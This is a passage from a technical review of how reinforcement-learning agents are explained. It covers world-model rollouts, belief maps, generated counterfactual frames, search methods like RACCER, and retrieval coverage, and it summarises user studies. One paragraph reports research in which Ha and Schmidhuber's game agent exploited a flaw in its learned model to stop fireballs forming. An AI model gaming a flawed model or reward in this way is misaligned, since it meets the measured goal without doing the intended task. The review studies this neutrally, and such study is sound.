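Some agents plan with a learned model each time they act. Acharya and colleagues' agent simulates possible sequences of moves, ranks them by predicted reward, takes the first move of the best sequence, and then plans again. The top-ranked simulation is part of how the agent chose its move, so an explanation of that move should include the simulation, along with any errors in it.

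Suppose the warehouse robot plans with the model trained only on clear aisles. The model predicts a 40-second trip straight through the pallet, so the robot drives in. This rollout is useless as a forecast, but it explains the robot's decision. If the operator trained a better model on data from other warehouses, it would correctly predict that the robot stops at the pallet and backs out, but that prediction wouldn't explain to the user why the robot drove in.

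To explain a decision this way, an explainer needs the rollouts that the planner computed when it made the decision. Rollouts drawn later from the same model may differ, and they may cover options that the planner barely examined. The user's foil is likely to be one of those options. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied how prediction errors vary across action sequences in MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and reached superhuman play at Go and chess. They trained agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. At states from the agents' own play, they tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the predicted rewards with the true ones. The error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. MuZero's search also favours actions that its policy network already prefers, so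 it tends to avoid the sequences where its model is least accurate.

With MuZero the problem is more basic, because a rollout may contain no picture to show people. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and the agent's choices, but not to reproduce the next observation. A rollout is therefore a sequence of internal states with scores attached.

Many agents don't plan when they act. Some trained inside a learned model and then act directly from a policy network. A rollout from that model can show what the agent practised on, but the agent didn't consult it before acting. Others learned without a transition model, so an explainer who wants a generated trajectory has to fit a separate model. The resulting trajectory is a forecast of what the agent will do, and its usefulness depends on its accuracy.

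An agent without a transition model can still have expectations of a sort, because its action values summarise the futures it met in training. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, found a way to record them. Alongside each action value, their method learns a *belief map* $H_{s,a}$, which holds the expected number of future visits to every state and action, with later visits counting for less. It updates the map whenever the agent updates the value, so the two always agree:

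$$\sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

$R$ is the reward for each state and action. If the warehouse robot values the short aisle at −40, its belief map should show 40 one-second steps at −1 each. The agreement is exact when the agent stores its values in a table that starts at zero, but only approximate with neural networks.

Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored games. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early because it greatly overestimated the chance of going over 21, as its belief map showed. A simulation of its play would have shown that it stopped early, but not why.

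A mismatch between beliefs and simulation doesn't always reveal an error, though. In a pole-balancing task, the simulation followed a single path while the belief map was spread over many. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent's coarse view of its surroundings, in which several slightly different starting positions look the same but lead to different futures.

They also prove that nobody can recover these expectations afterwards from the action values alone. In their example, an agent can go up or down and earn a final reward of 2 either way. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, so nobody can tell from the values which route the agent expects to take. It is still possible to simulate the finished policy, but a simulation shows what the agent will do rather than what it expects.

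Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) provide an example of each arrangement in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*. Their model is a network of cause-and-effect links between quantities such as speed and angle, and they use it to simulate what follows an action and trace the path from action to reward. For a spacecraft-landing task, they took a finished policy, recorded 150,000 steps of its behaviour, and fitted the model afterwards. They found no quantity that influenced whether the craft came to rest, and concluded that resting was not important to the policy. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the missing link means that those 150,000 steps contained too little information about coming to rest. The policy learned from other data, which may have contained plenty.

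Yu and colleagues trained a policy for a task in the strategy game StarCraft II on simulated data from the same model that they later used to explain it. The model had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money, although in the game more workers bring in more money. They attribute the missing link to the agent having rarely tried building more workers. Although the model is wrong about the game, it is informative about what the agent learned from, because the simulated runs couldn't show that extra workers bring in more money. The missing link may also be partly due to the statistical threshold they set for accepting a link.

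### An agent that trained where nobody fired

Ha and Schmidhuber's game agent is a good test of this distinction because it failed when its own model was wrong. In the game, monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves, trained a model on them, and trained the agent entirely inside that model. The agent doesn't plan ahead, but it receives the model's running memory of the game as an input.

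A setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the model samples the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of several temperatures, then tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

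Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. A recording would show such an agent dying after five or six seconds, and an accurate separate model would predict the same, but neither would explain why the trained agent played so badly.

A rollout from the model the agent trained in explains why it doesn't dodge. At a temperature of 0.10, the model nearly always picks the most likely next frame, and the monsters never fire, whatever the player does. The agent had no reason to learn to dodge. The same rollout is wrong by a factor of more than ten as a forecast of the agent's performance in the real game.

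The other rows of the table come close to proving that the missing fireballs caused the failure, which the rollout alone wouldn't prove. When Ha and Schmidhuber changed the temperature and trained the agent again, the real score rose from 193 to 1,092. The logic is the same as retraining an agent without part of its data, except that they changed the model instead of the recordings.

In earlier experiments, the monsters did fire in the model, but the agent found ways of moving that stopped fireballs from forming or made them vanish in mid-air. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as an agent exploiting a flaw in its model to win. Such a rollout shows a developer which flaw to fix, but a user who takes it for a forecast would believe that the player can put out fireballs by walking around. Anyone who shows a rollout from an agent's own model therefore needs to label it as what the agent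 trained on or planned with.

### Real and imagined runs on the same grid

Acharya and colleagues compared real and imagined runs to look for the conditions under which the agent behaves in different ways. They didn't show individual runs to anyone.

The task takes place on an 8 by 8 grid with an agent, a goal, three fuel pods and the adversary, all in random positions. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal without getting caught, and it earns extra reward for collecting fuel on the way. Only the agent and the adversary move, so the world model only has to predict their movements.

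From each state, the researchers computed 132 features, such as the distance from the agent to the goal and whether the adversary is closer to the goal than the agent is. They labelled each moment with a strategy according to what the agent reached next, for example the goal or the fuel pod nearest to it. Then they fitted decision trees, which predict a label by applying a series of simple tests to the features. One kind of tree predicted from the starting positions whether the agent would succeed. The other predicted the agent's current strategy and used only successful runs. They tested every tree on the same real data.

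| The tree predicts | Fitted to | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Real runs | 86.9% | 65.9% |
| Success or failure | Imagined runs | 85.9% | 63.1% |
| Strategy | Real runs | 78.4% | 43.6% |
| Strategy | Imagined runs | 75.5% | 37.8% |

Trees fitted to imagined runs were almost as accurate as trees fitted to real ones. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If an agent succeeded in 85% of runs, a tree that always predicted success would have an accuracy of 85% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. All the trees have much lower balanced accuracy, and the gap between real and imagined runs is wider. For strategies, the gap doubles from about 3 points to 6. The trees miss many of the agent's rarer strategies, and those fitted to imagined runs miss more of them.

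The trees for real and imagined runs also order the conditions differently. A user who read both would get two different accounts of what matters most to the agent, even though the trees are nearly equally accurate. This can happen because many of the 132 features overlap. An agent that is close to the goal is often also far from the fuel, so a tree can use either feature and predict about equally well.

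Acharya and colleagues suggest that the different order could show how the model differs from the real environment, and leave this for future work. But decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their data, so two trees fitted to separate batches of real runs might also differ. Without comparing two such trees, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the world model.

The agent plans with the same model that generates the imagined runs, so those runs show how it behaves in the world it plans for. A model fitted separately might give different results. The experiment also didn't test the main reason for generating examples, which is to reach situations that the recordings lack. It used random starting positions, which real runs can cover just as well.

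### Generating the scene the agent needed

A forward model can show what would have happened if the agent had done what the user wanted. Singh and colleagues argue that users often already know this. For example, someone who wanted a robot to take the short aisle knows where it leads, and wants to know why the robot didn't take it. Their *reverse world model* therefore predicts the state that should have come before the user's preferred action.

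The user names an action $a^{*}$, and the forward model predicts the state $s^{*}_{t+1}$ that this action would have led to. The reverse model takes the action and the predicted state and generates an earlier state $s^{*}_t$, which the user sees as a picture beside the real scene. If the robot took the long aisle because of a pallet, the picture should show the same junction without the pallet.

Singh and colleagues built this on DreamerV3, a widely used method for training agents inside a learned model. The reverse model learns from the same stored experience as the forward one, but with the order of events reversed and each image paired with the action that led to it. By Bayes' rule, it learns to approximate

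$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; d(s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $d(s_t)$ is how often the agent was in state $s_t$ during training, and $\pi$ is the mixture of policies it followed then. The formula favours common scenes in which the agent used to take that action. This makes the picture a reasonable guess at what the agent needs to see, but nothing in the procedure feeds the picture back to the current policy to confirm that it would now choose $a^{*}$. That check would be cheap, and it would turn the guess into direct evidence about the policy.

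To test the generated images on people, Singh and colleagues trained agents in a small game world to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. They then changed the kitchen and recorded the agents going wrong. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All 70 participants saw the recording, and 37 also saw a generated image beside each snapshot.

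| What had changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An unneeded object was gone | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A needed object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A needed object was gone | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four cases | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference is large, and it is statistically significant in each of the four cases. The generated images didn't slow people down: both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per case. People who saw the images also reported less mental effort, more satisfaction and more trust in the agent. The extra trust is hard to count as a benefit, since participants had just watched the agents go wrong four times.

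These results measure what the generated images added to a recording, but a recorded frame from training might have worked just as well. Singh and colleagues overfitted each agent by training it in a single unchanging kitchen, so that any alteration would confuse it. The reverse model learned from the same kitchen, so its images largely show the room as it was before the change, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. A third group of participants, shown recorded training frames instead of generated images, would have settled whether the model was needed.

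A generated image has a clearer advantage when no stored frame matches the situation. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model may do poorly in these situations, because it can only be as good as the experience it and the agent trained on. They suggest that agents may need to explore more widely during training before the model can make good predictions for unfamiliar scenes.

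## Plausibility of the examples

A generative model will produce an image of an unfamiliar scene even if it has learned nothing about such scenes, and the image may look convincing. Calling it "realistic" is ambiguous, because people use the word for four different properties: the example looks right, it obeys the environment's rules, the agent can reach it from its present state, and the agent is likely to reach it under its policy. An example can have one of these properties without having the next.

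### Four meanings of "realistic"

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to draw frames of Atari games. One of its Seaquest frames looks like a genuine screenshot but contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one.

Casual viewers easily miss faults in generated scenes. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024), ten raters saw short clips from a learned simulator of the game Doom next to clips of the real game. They picked out the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers, who knew the simulator's weaknesses, could often tell the two apart within a few seconds. *NeuralOS* (2025) reports near-chance accuracy for short clips of a simulated computer desktop, after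 the researchers cropped out the bottom of the screen to hide giveaways such as a flickering free-space counter.

For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined videos from five leading generators in scenes where physics matters. They found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of the videos shown from an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Software can't yet replace these experts. In *Principia* (2026), the best model that reads both images and text was 67% accurate at telling physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones, and most such models were close to chance.

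An example that obeys every rule may still be out of reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, built a grid game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. It can't drop either item. A scene in which it carries nothing is perfectly legal, but an agent that has picked up the sword can never get back to it. Zhao and colleagues call a target $g$ feasible within $\tau$ steps of state $s$ if

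$$p\big(D_{\pi}(s, g) \le \tau\big) > 0$$

where $D_{\pi}(s,g)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $s$ to $g$ for the first time when it follows policy $\pi$. A state is reachable if some policy, given enough time, makes this probability positive. In one of their experiments, about 3% of a generator's proposals were states that can't exist in the game, such as a grid with no agent on it. About 5% were legal states that the agent could no longer reach. A check of the rules alone would have missed the larger group.

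Reachability only requires that some policy could produce the example, but a user wants to understand the policy the agent actually follows. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes an agent that needs a key to open a door and can pick up a red one or a blue one. An explanation might show that the agent would have gone to the door if it had collected the red key first. That may be true, and the agent could have collected the red key, but if its policy prefers the blue key, the explanation misleads the user about how the agent behaves.

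The raw probability of a trajectory is a poor guide to its plausibility, because it shrinks with every step. If an agent takes 500 actions, each with probability 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, although every action was typical. It makes more sense to compare trajectories of the same length, or to look for single actions that the policy would hardly ever take.

An accurate recording looks right, obeys the rules and shows something the agent could reach, because the agent did reach it. But this holds only for the circumstances at the time. Suppose the warehouse operator uses a run from last spring to explain a decision the robot made today. If someone has since moved the shelves, the robot can't get from today's junction to the scene in the recording. The recording may also show a rare event, such as a random exploratory move into the shelving.

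### Generated frames against real neighbours

Olson and colleagues came closest to directly testing retrieval against generation with human users. To explain why an agent did not choose another action, they looked for the smallest change to the game frame that would have made it do so.

Olson and colleagues start from the agent's internal representation of a frame, the list of numbers that its network computes before choosing an action. An encoder turns this into a description of the scene that is supposed to contain no information about the agent's choice. They trained the encoder against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict the action from the description while the encoder learns to make those predictions uncertain. A generator then learns to rebuild the original frame from the description and the agent's action probabilities $\pi(s)$.

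The method produces an alternative frame by keeping the description and changing the probabilities, which should alter only the parts of the picture that matter to the action. The probabilities can't be arbitrary, because the agent might never produce such a combination and the generator would draw nonsense. Another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, therefore learns what the agent's internal representations normally look like. The method uses it to move in small steps from the present representation towards one that favours the desired action, and takes the new probabilities from the representation it reaches.

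In the first study, 30 people rated frames for realism on a six-point scale. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and frames from a cut-down version of the generator 1.93. Generated frames came fairly close to real ones, but the ratings only measure whether a frame looks right, so people might give the frame with two submarines a high score.

The second study used two agents that play Space Invaders. One was normal, and the other couldn't see the player's laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. Participants had to identify the flawed agent, first without explanations and again after seeing them. One group saw generated frames, and the other saw *nearest neighbours*, the most similar frames from real play in which the agent chose the alternative action.

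| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The generated frames helped a great deal, and people who saw real frames ended up slightly below chance. In one passage, Olson and colleagues write that the neighbours helped significantly, but their table shows a fall of 16 percentage points.

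The result is probably due in large part to how much the neighbours differed from the frame being explained. They came from games in which the agent sometimes acted at random, and they were often very different from that frame. When the aliens, the shots and the cannon have all moved, a viewer can't tell which difference changed the agent's action. A generated frame keeps most of the scene fixed. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) suggest in *GANterfactual-RL* that this revealed the flaw, because other objects kept changing from frame to frame while the cannon that the agent couldn't see stayed where it was.

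That clue works even if the agent would not take the action a frame is meant to produce, such as firing. Most of the frames that helped people spot the flaw probably failed in this way. Huber and colleagues later fed frames from this generator back to the same two agents. Only 18% of the frames made the normal agent take the intended action, and only 17% did so for the flawed agent. The game has six actions, so frames drawn with no regard to the requested action would do about as well. The test may be a little harsh, because these agents normally see the last four frames of the game and the researchers gave them four copies of a single frame, so nothing appeared to move.

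The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that people are better at finding out what an agent ignores when they see a small edit to the present scene than when they see a real scene that differs in many ways. A larger archive would contain closer neighbours, and a simulator could make the small edit without a generator by moving the cannon a few pixels. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports a similar result outside reinforcement learning. Novices learning an abstract game were shown examples of better inputs, and they learned more from examples that differed as little as possible from their own attempts than from examples restricted to cases found in the training data.

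### Translating a frame from one action to another

Huber and colleagues wanted a generator whose output depends more on the requested action. They treat the problem like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. Frames in which the agent goes left form one category, and frames in which it goes right form another. The generator $G(s, a')$ translates frame $s$ into the category for action $a'$.

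Its training has three parts. A discriminator tries to tell real frames from generated ones, which pushes the generator towards frames that look right. The discriminator also guesses which action the agent would take in a frame, and the generator earns a better score when the guess is $a'$. The last part penalises needless changes by translating the frame to the new action and back to the old one, $a$, and measuring how much has been lost:

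$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\big\rVert_1$$

During training, the agent labels only the real frames. The discriminator learns to predict those labels, and the generator learns to produce frames that pass the discriminator. A generated frame can therefore pass without having the intended effect on the agent. Huber and colleagues measured how often generated frames did have that effect, which they call *validity*. It was 46% to 59% for three Pac-Man agents, 70% for the normal Space Invaders agent and 53% for the flawed one. The older generator achieved 17% to 28% on the same five agents.

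The quality of the recordings affects the quality of the generated frames. Huber and colleagues collected 400,000 states per agent and had the agent act at random 20% of the time to add variety. They discarded the states with random actions. For the Pac-Man agents, they also removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. When they skipped this cleaning for one agent, validity fell from 59% to 45%.

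They then tested both generators on people. The three Pac-Man agents had learned from different rewards, so one hunted blue ghosts, one went for power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five important frames per agent, picked with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and named the object that mattered most to each agent, for a maximum of three points. The 30 people who saw only the recorded frames averaged 0.8 points. The average was 1.18 for the 28 people who also saw frames from Olson and colleagues' generator, and 1.65 for the 23 who also saw frames from the new one.

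The new generator's lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant. Huber and colleagues expected the older generator to mislead people and do worse than no explanation, and they tested only for that, so the evidence for its apparent benefit is weaker. As in the kitchen study by Singh and colleagues, no group saw recorded alternatives for comparison.

Neither generator helped people choose the right agent for a task, such as scoring many points or surviving for a long time. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the one that hunted them survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone who understood both strategies could easily choose the wrong agent.

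Participants who saw no generated frames were more satisfied than those who saw the older generator's frames (3.77 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale). The new generator did not improve satisfaction. Some participants complained about visual artefacts. So how plausible the frames look may matter more for whether people accept an explanation than for whether they learn from it.

### Searching the real environment

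Gajcin and Dusparic's method, RACCER, does not use a generator. It searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that takes the agent from the present state $x$ to a state $x'$ in which it would choose the requested action $a'$. It runs the actions in the real environment, so the result is a simulator rollout, and the user can see the actions that lead to $x'$ as well as $x'$ itself.

The search builds a tree of possible futures and scores each branch on three quantities, all of which should be low:

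$$R = \text{length of } A, \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{t}\operatorname{softmax}\big(Q(x_t,\cdot)\big)[a_t], \qquad S = 1 - P\big(\pi(x') = a'\big)$$

$R$ measures how far away the new state is, scaled between 0 and 1. $S$ is the chance that the plan fails because the environment is partly random, estimated from ten trial runs of the same actions. $F$ is meant to measure how unlikely the agent is to take this route. Gajcin and Dusparic call this property "fidelity", although it concerns likelihood under the policy rather than what causes the agent's decisions.

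$F$ is only a rough measure even of likelihood. The agents in these experiments normally take the action with the highest estimated value, but the softmax gives every action some probability. An action that the agent would never take can therefore score well if its estimated value is close to the highest. Longer routes also tend to score worse, even when their steps are typical.

The search minimises a weighted sum of the three. The published weights are all −1, which would favour long, improbable and unreliable routes. The routes in the results are short, so the paper and the code probably use opposite signs. Finally, RACCER discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose $a'$.

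Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with Huber and colleagues' generator in two small games. In the first, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid must line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls can block the shot, and they can grow back or be rebuilt after the agent removes them. In the second, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal and sometimes fails to move when it stands on ice.

| | Dragon: generator | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: generator | Lake: RACCER |
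|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that got an example | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Examples that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Examples in which the agent takes the requested action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Distance score (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design. It can't break rules that the real game enforces, and it discards examples that fail to produce the requested action. It also optimises the distance score directly. It could have done badly on the share of requests it answers. The generator seems to do better on this measure, but at most 58% of its answers in the dragon game were useful, because in the rest the agent did not take the requested action. RACCER gave a sound answer to 75.4% of the same requests.

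RACCER also returned no example for many requests that had no good answer. In the dragon game, 123 of 500 requests got no example, and in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. For instance, an agent never needs to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. Excluding those 80, RACCER answered 377 of 420 requests, or about 90%. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 failures were also requests for actions that a well-trained agent would never take. It is useful to tell users that the agent wouldn't take an action from a given state, but a generator that always draws something can't show this. RACCER can't reliably show it either, because an empty result may only mean that the search stopped too early.

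In Frozen Lake, every generated state was legal, but almost none were found to be reachable. The legality rules were lenient, accepting any grid with an agent and a goal on it. To test reachability, the researchers looked for each generated state in a tree of the agent's possible futures, up to 20 actions deep, and gave it the worst score if they couldn't find it. The generator changed 61% of a state's features on average, compared with 14% for RACCER, so it was probably producing a different lake layout.

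The comparison puts the generator at a disadvantage because Huber and colleagues designed it for images. Gajcin and Dusparic think this may be why it also did worse on measures it was trained to do well on, such as keeping changes small.

Both methods can perform worse on badly trained agents, which are the ones developers most need to understand. Gajcin and Dusparic repeated the tests on agents with a tenth of the training. In the dragon game, the share of generated states that were legal fell from 76% to 47%. An undertrained agent acts somewhat randomly, so similar frames end up in different categories and the generator has no clear pattern to learn. RACCER's performance stayed steady in that game, but in Frozen Lake the share of requests it answered fell from 80.75% to 43.5%.

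### Did the better examples help people?

Gajcin and Dusparic showed examples from the dragon game to 121 people, of whom 58 saw the generator's examples and 63 saw RACCER's. Participants studied ten situations for each of two agents. Each situation came with two alternative states, one in which the agent would supposedly chop and one in which it would supposedly shoot. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without help.

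The generator group predicted correctly 70.94% of the time and the RACCER group 76.19%, a small but statistically significant difference. The false examples are a likely cause. If some of the generator's pictures show an agent "about to shoot" that would really have moved, people who learn from them will predict badly. Confusion over impossible scenes can't be the cause, because the researchers showed everyone only states that obey the rules. Every group saw alternative states, so it isn't clear how much either kind helped.

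When asked which of the two agents they would use to save costs and which to finish quickly, people did little better than guessing. The generator group chose correctly in 58.62% of cases and the RACCER group in 53.17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People rated RACCER's examples as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, the same two researchers and a colleague moved the comparison to a larger task, in which an agent shifts bicycles between five docking stations. They also rebuilt the generator to work with lists of numbers, which removes the objection that it was made for images. Its examples still broke the task's rules in 18% of cases, for example by giving a station more bicycles than it can hold, while those from three versions of RACCER never did.

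This time every method answered 99% of the requests, probably because the researchers asked for any state that would change the agent's action, which is much easier to find than one that leads to a particular action. After more than half a day of training, the generator needed less than a millisecond per example, while the searches took between 35 and 191 seconds. The searches also require an environment that can be reset to any earlier state, and the researchers had to add that function to the bicycle simulator themselves. They did not run a user study.

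### From single states to rollouts

Both generators produce a single state without showing how the agent would reach it. A learned transition model produces the whole path, so not all of the results apply to it.

Rollouts mostly avoid the problem of false labels, because the policy itself chooses each action and no generator has to predict which scene would make the agent turn left. However, the picture shown to the user may not match the policy's input. In DreamerV3, which Singh and colleagues built on, the policy acts on a compressed state, and a separate decoder turns that state into a picture for people. The picture could show a clear aisle while the compressed state still contains traces of a pallet. An explainer can check for this by feeding the decoded picture back through the agent and seeing whether it chooses the same action.

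Illegal and unreachable states remain a problem. Every state in a rollout from the present state is reachable if each predicted step is possible, but one impossible step is enough to make the later states unreachable. Errors also tend to build up because each prediction starts from the previous one.

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy on a learned transition model. They trained an evaluator to estimate how many steps the agent would need to get from one state to another, giving a probability for each possible number. A transition model that predicts one step ahead should only predict states that are one step away. If the evaluator gives that distance very little probability, the prediction is suspect and the agent doesn't learn from it. The evaluator needs bad examples during training, so they gave it states generated by the model and real states from other episodes that the agent might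 be unable to reach from its current state. Agents in the sword-and-shield game performed significantly better with this filter than without it.

An explainer could use the same filter to cut off a rollout at the first doubtful step, although Zhao and colleagues tested only its effect on agents' performance. Where the rules are known, writing them down is simpler and safer. A line of code can check that no station holds more bicycles than it has room for, and the warehouse operator could check every predicted position against a floor plan. The learned evaluator is for environments whose rules nobody can list. Much like the transition model, it learns what is possible from the agent's experience, so it may accept a trip through a pallet if neither model's training data included one.

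## Coverage of rare and unseen situations

If the archive contains no run with a pallet, the operator can't look up what the robot does at a blocked aisle, and a model trained on that archive has nothing to learn it from. How much this matters depends on what users ask. *Coverage* is the share of the situations users may ask about for which a source can supply a sound example:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{q} w(q)\,c(q)$$

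Here $w(q)$ is the share of users' questions that concern situation $q$, and $c(q)$ is 1 if the source has a sound example of it and 0 otherwise. People mostly ask for explanations when something goes wrong. If 40% of the operator's questions are about blocked aisles, an archive of clear-aisle runs has a coverage of at most 60%, even though it represents 99.9% of the robot's operating time.

Researchers seldom measure coverage. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods that explain a decision by showing a changed input that would have altered it. Only 22% reported coverage, and their definitions differed. The paper recommends counting the share of cases in a dataset that have a good explanation. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) counts a stored case as good if it had a different outcome and differs from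 the query in no more than two features. For an agent, however, the cases in the dataset are the situations it has already met. A score averaged over them gives an aisle blocked by a pallet a weight of one in 1,000, or zero if the dataset has no such case. The weights therefore need to come from users' questions.

### How many runs it takes

If a situation occurs independently in each run with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ runs is

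$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the pallet, $p$ is 0.001, so 500 runs have about a 39% chance of including at least one encounter. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 runs and reaches 95% with about 3,000. With 3,000 runs, the operator should still expect only about three encounters, too few to tell whether the robot usually enters the blocked aisle or only sometimes does.

Questions that combine conditions are much harder to cover. If the robot's battery is low in one run in 50, independently of the pallets, then a low battery and a blocked aisle coincide once in 50,000 runs. The operator would need about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of recording one such case.

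The formula underestimates the chance that an archive misses a rare event when such events come in clusters. A pallet that stays in the aisle all afternoon blocks many consecutive runs, so the same average rate produces fewer separate incidents. An archive without pallets also doesn't show that pallets are very rare, because finding none in 500 independent runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as one in 170.

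No number of runs helps if the agent's policy never leads it into the situation, because $p$ is then zero.

### When nothing similar is stored

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) searches an archive for exact matches to conditions that users set on a clip's first frame, its last frame and what happens in between. A user could ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 queries for a simulated highway and about 10.9 billion for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One clip can satisfy many queries, but no library of clips will satisfy them all. If no clip meets every condition, the search returns none rather than an unrelated one.

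The disadvantage is that an expert has to define the conditions in advance, so users can't search for anything the menus can't express, however large the library is. When the researchers let people type freely in early trials, they got requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which were too vague to search for.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is more flexible. It returns the stored state $s$ that is closest to the query $q$ by some measure of distance $d$:

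$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s \in \mathcal{D}} d(q, s)$$

A search always returns a result unless the archive $\mathcal{D}$ is empty. If no run in the archive contains a pallet, a search for an aisle blocked by one returns a clear aisle.

*Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (Malato and Hautamäki, 2025) uses retrieval to predict whole runs. The method finds stored moments that resemble the present one and were followed by the chosen action, uses what came next as its prediction, and then searches again from that prediction. Because successive matches can come from different runs, the result is no longer a recorded trajectory. In a racing game, the better versions matched or beat PlaNet, a learned world model, over 20 steps. They did worse in Minecraft, which has a nearly endless variety of scenes. The version that copies the single closest match produced sharp pictures that gradually drifted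 from the real sequence, while PlaNet's were blurrier but more accurate in overall structure. Malato and Hautamäki conclude that their method depends on how well the stored trajectories cover the possible scenes.

A retrieved picture can therefore be sharp even when the match is poor. A retrieval system should report the distance to the match and return no result when that distance is too large. To set a limit, the operator could measure the distance from each recorded frame to its nearest neighbour in a different run and use the value that 95% of these distances fall below. The lack of a result is itself useful information, as it was for many of the requests that RACCER left unanswered.

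However, the distance has to measure something relevant. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) note that comparing images pixel by pixel isn't very meaningful, because the background dominates the result. A distant pallet covers few pixels, so a clear aisle could closely match a blocked one and pass even a strict limit on distance. Comparing the agent's internal representations can also fail, because an agent that never learned to notice pallets may represent both aisles in nearly the same way. For this question, the safest search would use an explicit label for whether the aisle is blocked.

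### Ten videos and an unfamiliar room

Frost and colleagues tested what happens when people have to judge a situation that the videos they watched don't cover. They showed each participant ten videos of their grid-world agent, which always started in the top-left of four connected rooms during training. One group saw randomly chosen runs. A second group saw runs that contained the agent's most decisive moments, or critical states. A third group saw runs in which the agent took over from states spread across all four rooms.

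In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it had not started during training. They then had to say which of three continuations showed what it really did. In the second task, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from a given state.

| Videos shown | Chose the right continuation | Participants | Predicted success or failure correctly | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
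| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Diverse states | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

In the first task, people who saw the diverse videos did about as well as chance, which was 33%. They did statistically significantly better than the other groups, but mainly because those groups did so badly. The agent usually succeeded from its familiar room and failed from the new one, and one of the two wrong continuations showed a policy that always succeeded. People who had watched ten runs from the familiar room probably expected the agent to succeed everywhere, an assumption Frost and colleagues noticed in some participants. The study had no group that answered without watching videos, so it can't show whether the videos created this false impression or failed to correct it.

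The groups did not differ significantly in the second task, which used two agents that could each succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups.

This is weak evidence that diverse examples help, because the first task had only ten people per group. The conditions were also favourable. Frost and colleagues wrote the exploration policy by hand for a small grid, where it could pick any reachable square and walk there. In a larger environment, an agent would have to learn to explore and might never find the rooms that matter. The diverse videos were also simulator rollouts, so no learned model had to predict the unfamiliar rooms.

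### Searching a generator for revealing situations

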